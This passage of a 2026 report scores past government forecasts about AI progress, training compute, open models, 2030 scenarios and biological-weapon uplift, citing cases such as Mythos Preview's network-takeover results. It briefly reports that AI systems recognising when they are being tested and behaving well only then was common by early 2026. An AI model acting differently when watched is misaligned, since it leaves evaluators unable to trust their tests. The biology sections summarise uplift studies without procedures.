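A scorer could date a model's abilities from the day it first existed inside the company, its release to selected organisations, its first independent test or its release to everyone. For Mythos Preview, these dates are far enough apart that the choice between them could change a verdict.

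Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it announced the model and said it would restrict the release to launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations. Some partners had already been using it for several weeks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that one of the main reasons for limiting access was the model's skill at turning software flaws into complete attacks. The AI Security Institute's results were public before the end of April, when Help Net Security covered them in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic released the first model of this class to the public, Fable 5, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

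Suppose a forecast said that no AI model would be able to take over a simulated company network by itself before a certain deadline. The table shows how this invented forecast would turn out with two different deadlines. The last column shows how long a status judgement that no model could do this would have lasted if it had been published on 3 February 2026, the day the second full International AI Safety Report came out.

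| Date chosen | When | Deadline 31 March | Deadline 31 May | Status judgement lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal existence | 24 February | Wrong | Wrong | 21 days |
| Restricted release | 7 April | Held | Wrong | 63 days |
| First independent test | Later in April | Held | Wrong | 9 to 12 weeks |
| Public release | 9 June | Held | Held | 126 days |

The first row assumes that the early version was already good enough to finish the simulation. The last row is debatable too. Fable 5 has the same trained parameters as the restricted Mythos 5, but when its filters detect a hacking request, they block it or pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, with these filters, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, so the public arguably still did not have the full ability on 9 June.

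The internal date is closest to the state of the technology, but outsiders know it only if the company reveals it. Using it would make forecasts look worse simply because some developers are more open than others. The date of an independent test depends partly on when the testers get access and how busy they are. The date of public release depends on company policy. If a government correctly predicted that a model would be very good at hacking, and the developer held the model back for that reason, the prediction would look late or wrong if dated by public release.

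Restricted release is the best of the four because by then people outside the company have the model and can contradict the company's claims about it.

### Abilities nobody has used for harm

An attack becomes known only if somebody has access to a capable model and a reason to misuse it, and investigators then discover that AI was involved. Even a very capable model may therefore have no known attacks. The first users of Mythos Preview were organisations that Anthropic had chosen to defend important software, so a lack of attacks by them would be almost no evidence about the model's abilities.

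A long period without attacks is stronger evidence that models lack a capability when many people could have carried out an attack and others would probably have noticed. If models that supposedly make a certain kind of fraud easy were widely available for years and no such fraud appeared, that would be a reason to doubt the claim. Very few people try to make biological weapons, so years without a biological attack are much weaker evidence that models can't help with one.

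The opposite mistake is to count an ability as a harm. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June 2026 about 50 organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. An attacker could have exploited such flaws, but these organisations were looking for them in order to fix them. The UK's Annex B forecasts both abilities and harms. A test can settle its forecast about fully automated hacking, which is about what AI can do, but no test score could confirm its prediction that AI will make scams more frequent, because that is about harm.

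### The scoring rule

The checks use public evidence about models that a developer has released to at least some outsiders, including restricted releases but not purely internal models. For dated forecasts, they use the model's release date, even if the evidence appeared later, unless the ability depended on a tool that came out after the model. For status judgements, they use the date when contrary evidence became public.

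Where the evidence is mixed, the claim gets two verdicts. The strict verdict requires evidence from an independent test, a controlled trial or documented use, and the conditions must match the wording of the claim. The lenient verdict also accepts a simplified simulation or a developer's own test. Scores on knowledge tests count only for claims about knowledge, and a statement that a capability "could not be ruled out" is not enough for either verdict. For example, Mythos Preview could take over a company network by itself in April 2026 by the lenient standard, but this was still unproven by the strict standard if "a company network" includes a well-defended one.

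## Checking the forecasts of pace, computing power and open models

Any forecast about hacking or bioweapons depends on an assumption about how fast models improve, so this report checks the general forecasts first. They were fairly accurate about the speed of progress but less accurate about where it would come from.

### Whether progress would slow

In Annex B the UK Government called it "unlikely that the pace of technological development will slow" in the period to 2025, which puts the chance of a slowdown at about 30%. The forecast doesn't specify a measure of pace, so the scorer has to choose one. The length of task that AI agents can complete is a reasonable choice because the record goes back to 2019. Bengio and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months for six years, so on this measure progress did not slow and the forecast was correct. It scores 0.09.

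The forecast was the easier side to take because it allowed for both steady and faster progress, but informed people disagreed with it. Seven months later, Bengio's interim international report said that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely" while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The February 2026 edition similarly says that by 2030 progress could plateau, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. No outcome could contradict either statement. Annex B had to use a word from a probability table, and the word it used was a good choice.

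Annex B also contains a much safer forecast, that companies would "almost certainly" release larger and better language models. They did, and the forecast scores 0.0006. The annex then calls it "unclear" how far such models would improve practical applications by 2025, a statement that can't be scored.

### Forty to a hundred times the computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bengio's interim report of May 2024 projected that, if recent trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, with training methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. This projection is more specific than most trend extrapolations because it gives a date and a measure.

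The range depends on growth over three years, so small differences in the yearly rate matter a great deal.

| Growth per year | Growth over three years | Position in the forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times | About 40 times | Bottom |
| 4 times | 64 times | Inside |
| 4.6 times | About 100 times | Top |
| 5 times | 125 times | Above |

The last row uses the rate that Bengio and colleagues give in the 2026 edition for the most compute-intensive models. If that rate is right and lasts through 2026, the forecast was slightly too low.

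Estimates for individual models are more direct evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute whose data the international report uses, estimates that training Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Its estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, is roughly 5 × 10²⁶. Training compute therefore grew tenfold in about 19 months, or a little over fourfold a year. To reach 40 times the 2023 level by the end of 2026, the largest training run only had to grow another fourfold in the following year and a half, or about 2.6 times a year. If it grew four times a year, it would reach nearly 80 times the 2023 level.

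The forecast will therefore probably hold, but in early December 2026 it has to be marked "cannot be scored", because the deadline is still a few weeks away and the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Even with full information, the result could be disputed. If the largest model had used 150 times the compute, a strict scorer would say the range was too low, while a lenient one would point out that "some models" had still landed within it.

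Efficiency is harder to check. One method is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute, so the result depends on which models and tests a researcher compares. The forecast improvement of 3 to 20 times over three years means 1.4 to 2.7 times a year. The 2026 edition cites a 2024 study that found 2 to 6 times a year, which compounds to between 8 and 216 times over three years. The ranges overlap, but most of the newer one is higher, so if the forecast was wrong, it was probably too cautious. Multiplying the two parts of the original forecast gives an effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times, a range so wide that it was likely to contain the true figure.

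The 2026 edition will pose a different scoring problem. Its summary of the outlook to 2030 says that training compute could grow 125-fold, while the main text says that the current trend would lead to roughly 3,000-fold growth, about 25 times as much. The text does not reconcile the two figures, which correspond to three and about five years of fivefold annual growth.

### Progress after pre-training

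The early reports treated training compute as the main driver of progress. Bengio's interim report attributed recent advances mostly to developers continuously increasing the resources they used. In Annex A, the UK Government reported that some of the experts it consulted thought more compute and data would be enough, while others thought progress would also need better architectures, algorithms and hardware. The models that followed fell between these two views, because developers kept the existing architecture but trained and ran the models differently.

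One change was that developers used reinforcement learning much more. In this method, a developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its parameters to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more common. A model trained this way may also generate several solutions and compare them before it answers, and more compute at that stage improves the answer without further training.

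This weakens the link between training compute and ability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

A test in October 2026 shows that a model can solve more problems when given extra compute at the time of use. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours. Thirty experts graded the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888, about fifty times as much. A claim about what a model can do therefore needs to specify how much the user is willing to spend.

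The early reports don't deserve much blame for missing this, because OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024, four months after the interim report. Annex A mentions AI feedback during reinforcement learning and research into new kinds of training to improve planning and reasoning. But it lists only four things that could make the current approach falter: too little compute, a plateau in the gains from scale, too little high-quality data and slow adoption. A reader could reasonably have concluded that any of these would slow progress, when developers had another way to keep improving their models.

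In early 2026, it was still unclear how far these gains would extend. Bengio and colleagues warned that most of the evidence came from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

### Running out of text

Annex A also cites other researchers' estimate that demand for high-quality language data would "outstrip supply by 2026". The office added that developers had plenty of other unused data and were exploring synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI. Villalobos and colleagues, who produced the best-known estimate of this kind in 2022, later moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

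The claim cannot be scored, because it does not define "high-quality" and no outsider knows how much text the leading companies want or have. It is easier to check the accompanying concern that a shortage could hamper the development of more capable models. By the end of 2025, a shortage had not noticeably done so. According to Bengio and colleagues, training datasets had been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or nearly 16-fold over three years. In February 2026 they still listed scarce data as something that might slow progress.

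Reinforcement learning probably helped, because it relies more on problems with checkable answers than on new books and web pages. Annex A's experts did not expect data or compute to hold back the next generation of models, and they were right in the short term.

### Two difficult exams

The February 2026 report contains one forecast precise enough to score within the year. Experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that AI would correctly answer 55% of the "undergraduate-level" problems in FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the apparent source, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month.

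FrontierMath problems are harder than "undergraduate-level" suggests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is research mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. The record combines successes from different models and attempts, so it doesn't show that one model can solve every problem in a single run. But AI that can solve these research problems would very likely score at least 75% on the easier tiers. First Proof's results a month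 later, on a separate set of research problems, support the same conclusion.

Both thresholds therefore seem to have been reached by September 2026, seven months after the report came out and more than three years before the second deadline. The Brier score can't help assess a 50% forecast, because it is the same whatever happens, but the timing shows that the forecast was much too slow. If the experts had assumed the same chance of reaching 75% each month until the end of 2030, their forecast would have implied about an 8% chance of reaching it by September 2026.

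The experts have a partial excuse because the exam was faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 300 problems in the first three tiers, Epoch corrected 123 and removed five. If all of these had wrong official answers, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 57% on the old version. An earlier review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which would put the maximum score at roughly two-thirds. On either figure, no model could have scored 75% until the test was repaired. Scores from before and after the update are not comparable, and a careful forecaster working from the old results could easily have mistaken errors in the exam for limits of AI.

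Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many subjects, rose similarly. The best models scored about 26% in August 2025, shortly before the First Key Update. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that scored 74.2% in November 2026. That model used tools, which usually raise scores on this exam, so some of the 48-point difference may come from the test conditions. The rest is still a very large gain for 15 months and is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond mathematics and programming, although mathematics is the exam's biggest subject.

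### Which companies would lead

In Annex A, the UK Government judged it "highly likely" that a select few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, would develop frontier AI in the near future. It judged it "likely" that a few others with talent and large research budgets would enter the market within 18 months, by April 2025. These "could include Amazon and Apple".

New competitors arrived in time, so the forecast of new entrants held. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and xAI released Grok 3 in February. If "likely" means 55–75%, as in Annex B, the forecast scores about 0.12. The paper's two named examples, Apple and Amazon, were less useful. Apple had no frontier model by April 2025, and Amazon's own Nova models were not among the leaders. Neither name counts as an error, because the paper said "could". But a minister reading it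 in 2023 would have been watching two rich American companies, and the paper named no Chinese company.

### Open models

Annex B makes one of the clearest forecasts in the UK papers. It says open models were "highly unlikely" (10–20%) to be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025. "Commercial" has to mean closed here, since companies such as Meta and DeepSeek also publish open-weight models.

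The gap between open and closed models was wide when the UK Government made this forecast. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four tests into a single score, on which Meta's open model Llama 2 got 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not OpenAI's best model, got 75.7. By December 2024 the open model DeepSeek V3 had 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 95.5. From those last two scores alone, a forecaster might have expected open models to be ahead within weeks.

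Open models were still behind the best closed models, which had improved in the meantime. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each open model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, counting from the release of o1-preview. R1 caused alarm because it showed that a Chinese company could reproduce the new kind of reasoning model and give it away, but it did not overtake the best closed models.

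No open model did so later in 2025 either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones that September. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. The forecast therefore held on all three readings of "by 2025" and scores 0.02. Annex A also reported, without giving a date, that most of the experts consulted did not expect open models to catch up with the frontier companies, and by December 2026 they had not.

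The size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers measure.

| Measure | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November 2026; 93 days by 3 December |
| General index (Epoch AI) | Four months on average since January 2026 |
| Hacking (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) | 6–7 months |
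| Research mathematics (First Proof) | About ten months or more in October 2026 |

Raschka's two figures describe the same model. The gap is smallest on the day a new open model appears and grows until the next one, so an open-weight developer can make it look smaller by choosing the right date. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released, so open models are probably further behind the real frontier than the gap indicates.

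In the most striking result, from First Proof, a system built on the open model Kimi K3 solved none of the ten problems, and reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. Yet Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's index. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can train for well-known tests but not for problems they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.

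Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says open models have "caught up" on capability and price. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, bases this on a gap of three points between the best open and closed models. Its ranking from 1 September 2026 has closed models in the first four places and open ones in the next four. Open models are close enough for this to matter to a customer, but the ranking does not contradict Annex B, which called it highly unlikely that open models would be more capable than closed ones.

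The forecast was accurate, but it is less reassuring than it seems. The UK Government was worried that people could misuse open models without effective safeguards to stop them, and a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to be misused. If open models are four months behind, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available to download about four months later, or six or seven months later for hacking.

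## Checking the scenarios for 2030

No single event could prove the five scenarios for 2030 wrong, whereas Annex B's forecast on open models, published alongside them, would have been wrong if an open model had taken the lead in 2025. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), which is Annex A, warns that "scenarios are not predictions", and the Government Office for Science expected the real future to contain elements of all five.

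A scorer can still check whether the scenarios as a set allowed for what happened, and whether events followed the order and timing that a scenario gave. The first check has to look at combinations of features. Checking one feature at a time is too easy, because five long stories contain almost everything that could happen to AI. The second check matters because each scenario is a chain of causes, and an official who plans around it relies on that chain.

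### How the office built them

The office began with 27 things it was unsure about, such as whether AI would improve itself and how far supply chains would stay global. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one it described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Staff then compared the outcomes in pairs and removed the combinations that were inconsistent, which left 13. Experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting, so a scenario's selection doesn't mean it was likely.

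The office left new UK government action out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own policies against each one. It also left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need such action. If a harm in the scenarios has not arrived by 2030, the office may have misjudged the technology, or governments may have stepped in. Governments have already begun to do so; in 2026, for example, the US government asked developers to restrict models that were good at hacking. If 2030 turns out well, none of the five scenarios will look much like it.

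### The five worlds

The office scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means that powerful systems are available to anyone, and a low score means that a few companies control them.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers have released highly autonomous agents, and misuse and accidents have followed | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
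| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Big companies sell narrow but capable systems, including robots, that replace workers, and the public is angry | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many developers, some in authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle with fraud | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A big company has released what seems to be human-level general AI, and nobody can test it fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
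| AI Disappoints | Systems still make mistakes and need close supervision, and investors have moved on to fusion and quantum computing | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

In every row, safety scores 4 or 5 where a few companies control the best systems and 1 or 2 where anyone can have them. No scenario therefore combines poor safety with very capable AI controlled by a few companies. In the Knife's Edge scenario, testers suspect that the system behaves well only because it recognises a test. This partly fills the gap, although the office still gave the scenario a 4 for safety.

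Some of the trouble since then has come from the combination that the earlier scenarios left out. *AI Scenarios 2030*, the replacement set that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, cites a Chinese spying campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work, and North Korean operatives who used AI to get jobs at large American companies by fraud. Both groups used Anthropic's closed models. The report also acknowledges that no known method makes models reliably do what their operators intend. It replaces Knife's Edge with Take-Off, in which a few developers control the best systems and safety is scored 1.

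### Autonomous agents from open-source developers

In the first scenario in the UK government's Annex A, AI improves steadily, but human oversight is "generally still needed" until late in the decade. Conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and only the big companies can afford what is left. Open-source researchers therefore work on systems that need little computing power, helped by developers who left the big companies because they dislike how much power those companies hold.

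In the late 2020s these researchers combine several narrow systems into agents that can plan, learn to use new software and pursue a goal for a long time. Some agents pirate software or hijack other people's computers along the way. The big companies need a few weeks to catch up, during which attackers use the agents, first for cyber-attacks on infrastructure. By 2030 the intelligence services know of terrorists using the agents to develop bioweapons.

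Capable agents arrived before the "late 2020s", when the scenario expected them. By February 2026 the best models could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours, and in April Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network by itself. If the "late 2020s" begin in 2027, the scenario was about a year late, which is a small error for one written in 2023.

The statement about oversight has held up better. Even in the slowest of the office's 2026 scenarios, AI needs occasional human intervention in 2030, although it is more reliable than in 2026. In the 2023 scenario, autonomy arrives in a single breakthrough. In practice, agents became able to do much longer tasks while people still had to check their work.

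The scenario was wrong about who would build the agents first. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals did, using general-purpose models and enormous amounts of computing power, and open developers followed some months later. The order matters a great deal for policy because it affects who benefits from the delay. In the scenario, attackers benefit during the weeks when the big companies are behind, but in 2026 defenders benefited because they had Mythos Preview first.

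The office dropped this scenario in June 2026 and merged its themes into Take-Off. None of the five new scenarios scores above 3 for both capability and access, and the most open one assumes that progress slows. That fits the record so far, but officials who use the new set will no longer prepare for the case that came first in the old one.

### The turning points of 2025

Annex C lists "key turning points in 2025" for each scenario, which are its closest equivalent to dated forecasts. The text dates from January 2024, but the public did not see it until almost a third of 2025 had passed.

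| Scenario | Turning points for 2025 | Events by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict cuts chip supplies; open-source researchers make progress with less computing power; hostile groups follow them closely | Computing power kept growing; DeepSeek released a strong open model trained at low cost; state-backed groups adopted AI, but used closed models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow AI; lasting inflation leads firms to replace workers | Developers kept building general models; hiring slowed in exposed and entry-level jobs, with little proof that AI was the cause |
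| AI "Wild West" | Criminals sell add-ons for open models; new online platforms spread scams; AI from authoritarian states sells worldwide | Criminals used AI for fraud; Chinese models spread worldwide |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new architecture revives progress; companies race; firms that keep their workers do better; AI produces a major medical breakthrough and wins over the public | New training methods revived progress on the old architecture; companies raced; public opinion stayed mixed |
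| AI Disappoints | Delays over accuracy cause investors to flee and set off a brief financial crisis; the media mock AI companies | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled in 2025 |

Two of these turning points, the new platforms and the success of firms that keep their workers, are too vague to check. The Wild West scenario was most clearly right in predicting that cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states would find customers abroad. This had already begun with DeepSeek's R1 before the prediction was published. The rest of that scenario has held up poorly because it assumes that AI improves only moderately throughout the decade.

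AI Disappoints was the least accurate scenario. It predicted that AI in 2030 would struggle with complex reasoning and other tasks that take several steps, but models passed that point years early. Its prediction that organisations would adopt AI slowly was more accurate. According to the Government Office for Science, only about a quarter of firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

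Knife's Edge is the closest match overall. A few companies lead and compete fiercely, and their models improved quickly through the middle of the decade. In the scenario, testers struggle near 2030 with systems that recognise when they are being tested, a problem that was already common by early 2026. Some experts the Government Office for Science consulted had thought the scenario's outcomes implausible by 2030.

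The office also described "wildcards", radical outcomes that it considered possible but not likely by 2030. In one, "global dissonance", states introduce export controls, build their own chip industries and neglect safety to gain capability. Much of this had happened by early 2026. The United States, the EU and China were investing heavily in domestic chip production, and American policy had moved from safety towards growth. The United States had already restricted chip exports to China in 2022, so predicting export controls took no foresight, but the office underestimated how likely the rest was.

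### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues used these scenarios in their February 2026 report. The scenarios differ only in the pace of progress and cover every possible pace, so one of them has to be right, and it is more useful to ask which are still possible.

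The evidence has almost ruled out the first scenario, in which progress stalls. If a stall means that AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in February 2026, the scenario had already failed by that autumn, after Mythos Preview's results in hacking and GPT-6 Astra's in mathematics. Progress could still stop, but AI would already be more capable than it was that February. The Government Office for Science did not include a stall in its June 2026 scenarios. Their lowest capability score describes systems "substantially more capable than those available today", which already write nearly all code. In 2023, the lowest score described chatbots that respond when prompted and have human oversight.

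A slowdown is still possible. In the office's two slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, when computing power runs short or current designs reach their limits, so events in 2026 could not be evidence against either one.

Continued and accelerating progress both fit the evidence better, and it is hard to choose between them. According to the office, models could complete software tasks of only about 4 minutes in March 2024, so reaching 12 hours by February 2026 meant that task length doubled roughly every three months, compared with every seven months over the longer run. This is some evidence of acceleration, but it covers only software tasks. The office's Take-Off scenario depends on AI automating the research that improves AI, and in June 2026 the office could cite only one moderate breakthrough of that sort.

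### Whether a set of scenarios can fail

The scenarios range from a financial bust to human-level AI, so it seems impossible for events to contradict the whole set. Whatever 2030 is like, the office will be able to point to a scenario that contained part of it, and it has said in advance that none will describe the real future. Because the five scenarios are incompatible and have no probabilities attached, the office would earn no credit as a forecaster if one of them proved right.

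The office replies that scenarios are for testing policies. Officials imagine carrying out a plan in each scenario and look for where it would fail. A scenario can be useful for this even if it never happens, just as a fire drill is useful in a building that never burns down. The office also argues that more data and calculation cannot remove this kind of uncertainty.

This is a good reason to write scenarios but a weaker reason to leave out probabilities, because the people who use the scenarios have to decide which ones to spend time on. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and dropped both of the slow scenarios. Members of the public also judged likelihood when the office had 32 of them discuss the original five scenarios in workshops in 2023. The organisers told them that the scenarios were designed to concentrate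 on risks, but participants still saw the one about job losses as inevitable. Readers will estimate the probabilities themselves if the office does not, so even rough official estimates would help.

The reply also gives a way to judge whether the scenarios failed, since scenarios meant for testing policies should expose a bad policy. Suppose that in 2024 an official had proposed relying on the big AI companies to keep their closed models safe. Three of the five scenarios had a closed frontier, and the office had given all three a high score for safety. Anyone who judged the plan by those scores would have found nothing wrong with it.

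## Checking the biology judgements

Later tests can contradict the official judgements about biological weapons because, unlike the imagined scenarios for 2030, these judgements mostly describe models that already existed. Concern in the reports grew between 2023 and 2026, but the reports were still months behind the evidence on models' biological knowledge. Their judgements about what a beginner could do in a laboratory with a model's help were more cautious, and the best trial so far supports that caution.

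### The official line, 2023 to 2026

In its October 2023 discussion paper, the UK Government judged that the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security risks was "still limited". It said models could provide tailored scientific knowledge and some help with failed experiments, but it was unclear whether they added anything to a web search, "as studies do not yet control for this". The paper said that "significant barriers" remained for "novel laboratory work", but that better models and laboratory automation could reduce some of them.

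Seven months later, Bengio's interim report took much the same position. Some experts worried that AI could support the development of biological weapons, but there was "no strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk". This was partly because little research had been done. A few studies had compared AI with the internet, with mixed results, but none had tested whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work. The report left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons because there was too little research on them, and warned that future large-scale threats were "hard to rule out".

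The US Department of Homeland Security covered all four kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN) in a report delivered to the White House in April 2024 and released that June, as Axios reported in *DHS* (2024). According to Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024), the analysis came from the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office and its cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the main judgement, that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by giving attackers an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". This applies the same "may" to conceptualizing an attack, which takes knowledge, and to conducting one, which also takes materials and a working laboratory. Mary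 Ellen Callahan, who led the weapons office, was blunter in an interview, GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, saying that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors".

In January 2025 the first full international report described "growing evidence" that AI was lowering some barriers to making chemical and biological weapons "for both novices and experts". Much of the new evidence came from one model, OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. In tests of earlier models, people who used them had made plans no better than those made using only the internet. Graders preferred o1's plans to those of people with relevant PhDs 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its rating of biological risk from low to medium. But OpenAI had not tested whether o1 was useful to novices, so the claim about novices had much less support,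 though the report acknowledged that the practical value for them "remains uncertain".

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025) covers specialised tools trained on biological data. The committee judged that these tools could already design toxins, which would probably cause only local harm, and could model a few features linked to how dangerous an existing pathogen is. It found that no available tool had the "capability to design a virus de novo" (from scratch). It also called physical production a "significant bottleneck and barrier".

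Bengio's First Key Update, in October 2025, reported that AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", though the evidence was "limited and contested". The February 2026 edition said that several developers had added safeguards to new models because "they could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices". That statement is easy to confirm because it describes the companies' own doubts.

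### What models know

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. In its best-known result, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the model got 43.8% of the questions right and the virologists 22.1%.

Both scores look low because of the test's format. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it includes all the correct ones. An expert who knows most of the answer may therefore get no marks. The same rule applied to the model, so the comparison is still informative, but the virologists' score doesn't mean that they can solve only a fifth of the problems in their field.

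The test came out in April 2025, and the international report series first mentioned it six months later, in the First Key Update. Until then, the latest official figures on this kind of skill were in the January report, in which o1 found 73% of the errors in laboratory plans, compared with 57% for an earlier model. A reader could have concluded from those figures that models were becoming useful assistants, but not that one would soon outscore nearly all specialists.

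The 2026 review reports that AI agents also beat the median human expert at three kinds of computer-based laboratory work: designing DNA fragments, automating laboratory tasks and evading the screening of DNA orders.

A model's knowledge is dangerous only if people can get it out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested this on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. Those with a science background and programming experience each worked in just one of these conditions, usually on a single long task. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not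 use AI.

The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. Safeguards were apparently not the main reason, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could also be misused. The study was small and participants knew which condition they were in, but the difference between the groups was large. The study is good evidence that by mid-2025 AI greatly improved beginners' performance on written and computer-based biology tasks.

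### The safeguards of 2025

Between May and August 2025, three leading companies released models with extra protection against misuse for weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security against theft of the model and tighter limits on weapons-related use. One reason was a company trial in which novices made notably better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they used AI. OpenAI applied similar safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Google DeepMind did the same for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after deciding that the model's technical knowledge was enough to count as an early warning.

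None of these decisions shows that a novice could have made a weapon, but they are a fair test of another statement in the January 2025 report, that it was becoming "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". Four months later, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold. This was the most useful warning among the biology judgements because it correctly identified the next problem, which was that companies' tests would no longer reassure anyone.

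### Novices in the laboratory

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found much less benefit. Only nine of the 153 novices completed the core steps, four with AI and five without. A panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, overestimating both the novices and the models.

The AI group did better in the more detailed results. In the cell culture task, which involved growing living cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference could be due to chance, but it was larger and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

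Models helped least with assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People in the AI group asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less confident that AI was helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

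The type of work is a better explanation than model quality for why AI helped so much more in the computer-based study. A correct answer completes a task on a computer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the work by hand and notice when it is going wrong. Participants in both studies used the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so model quality cannot explain the difference.

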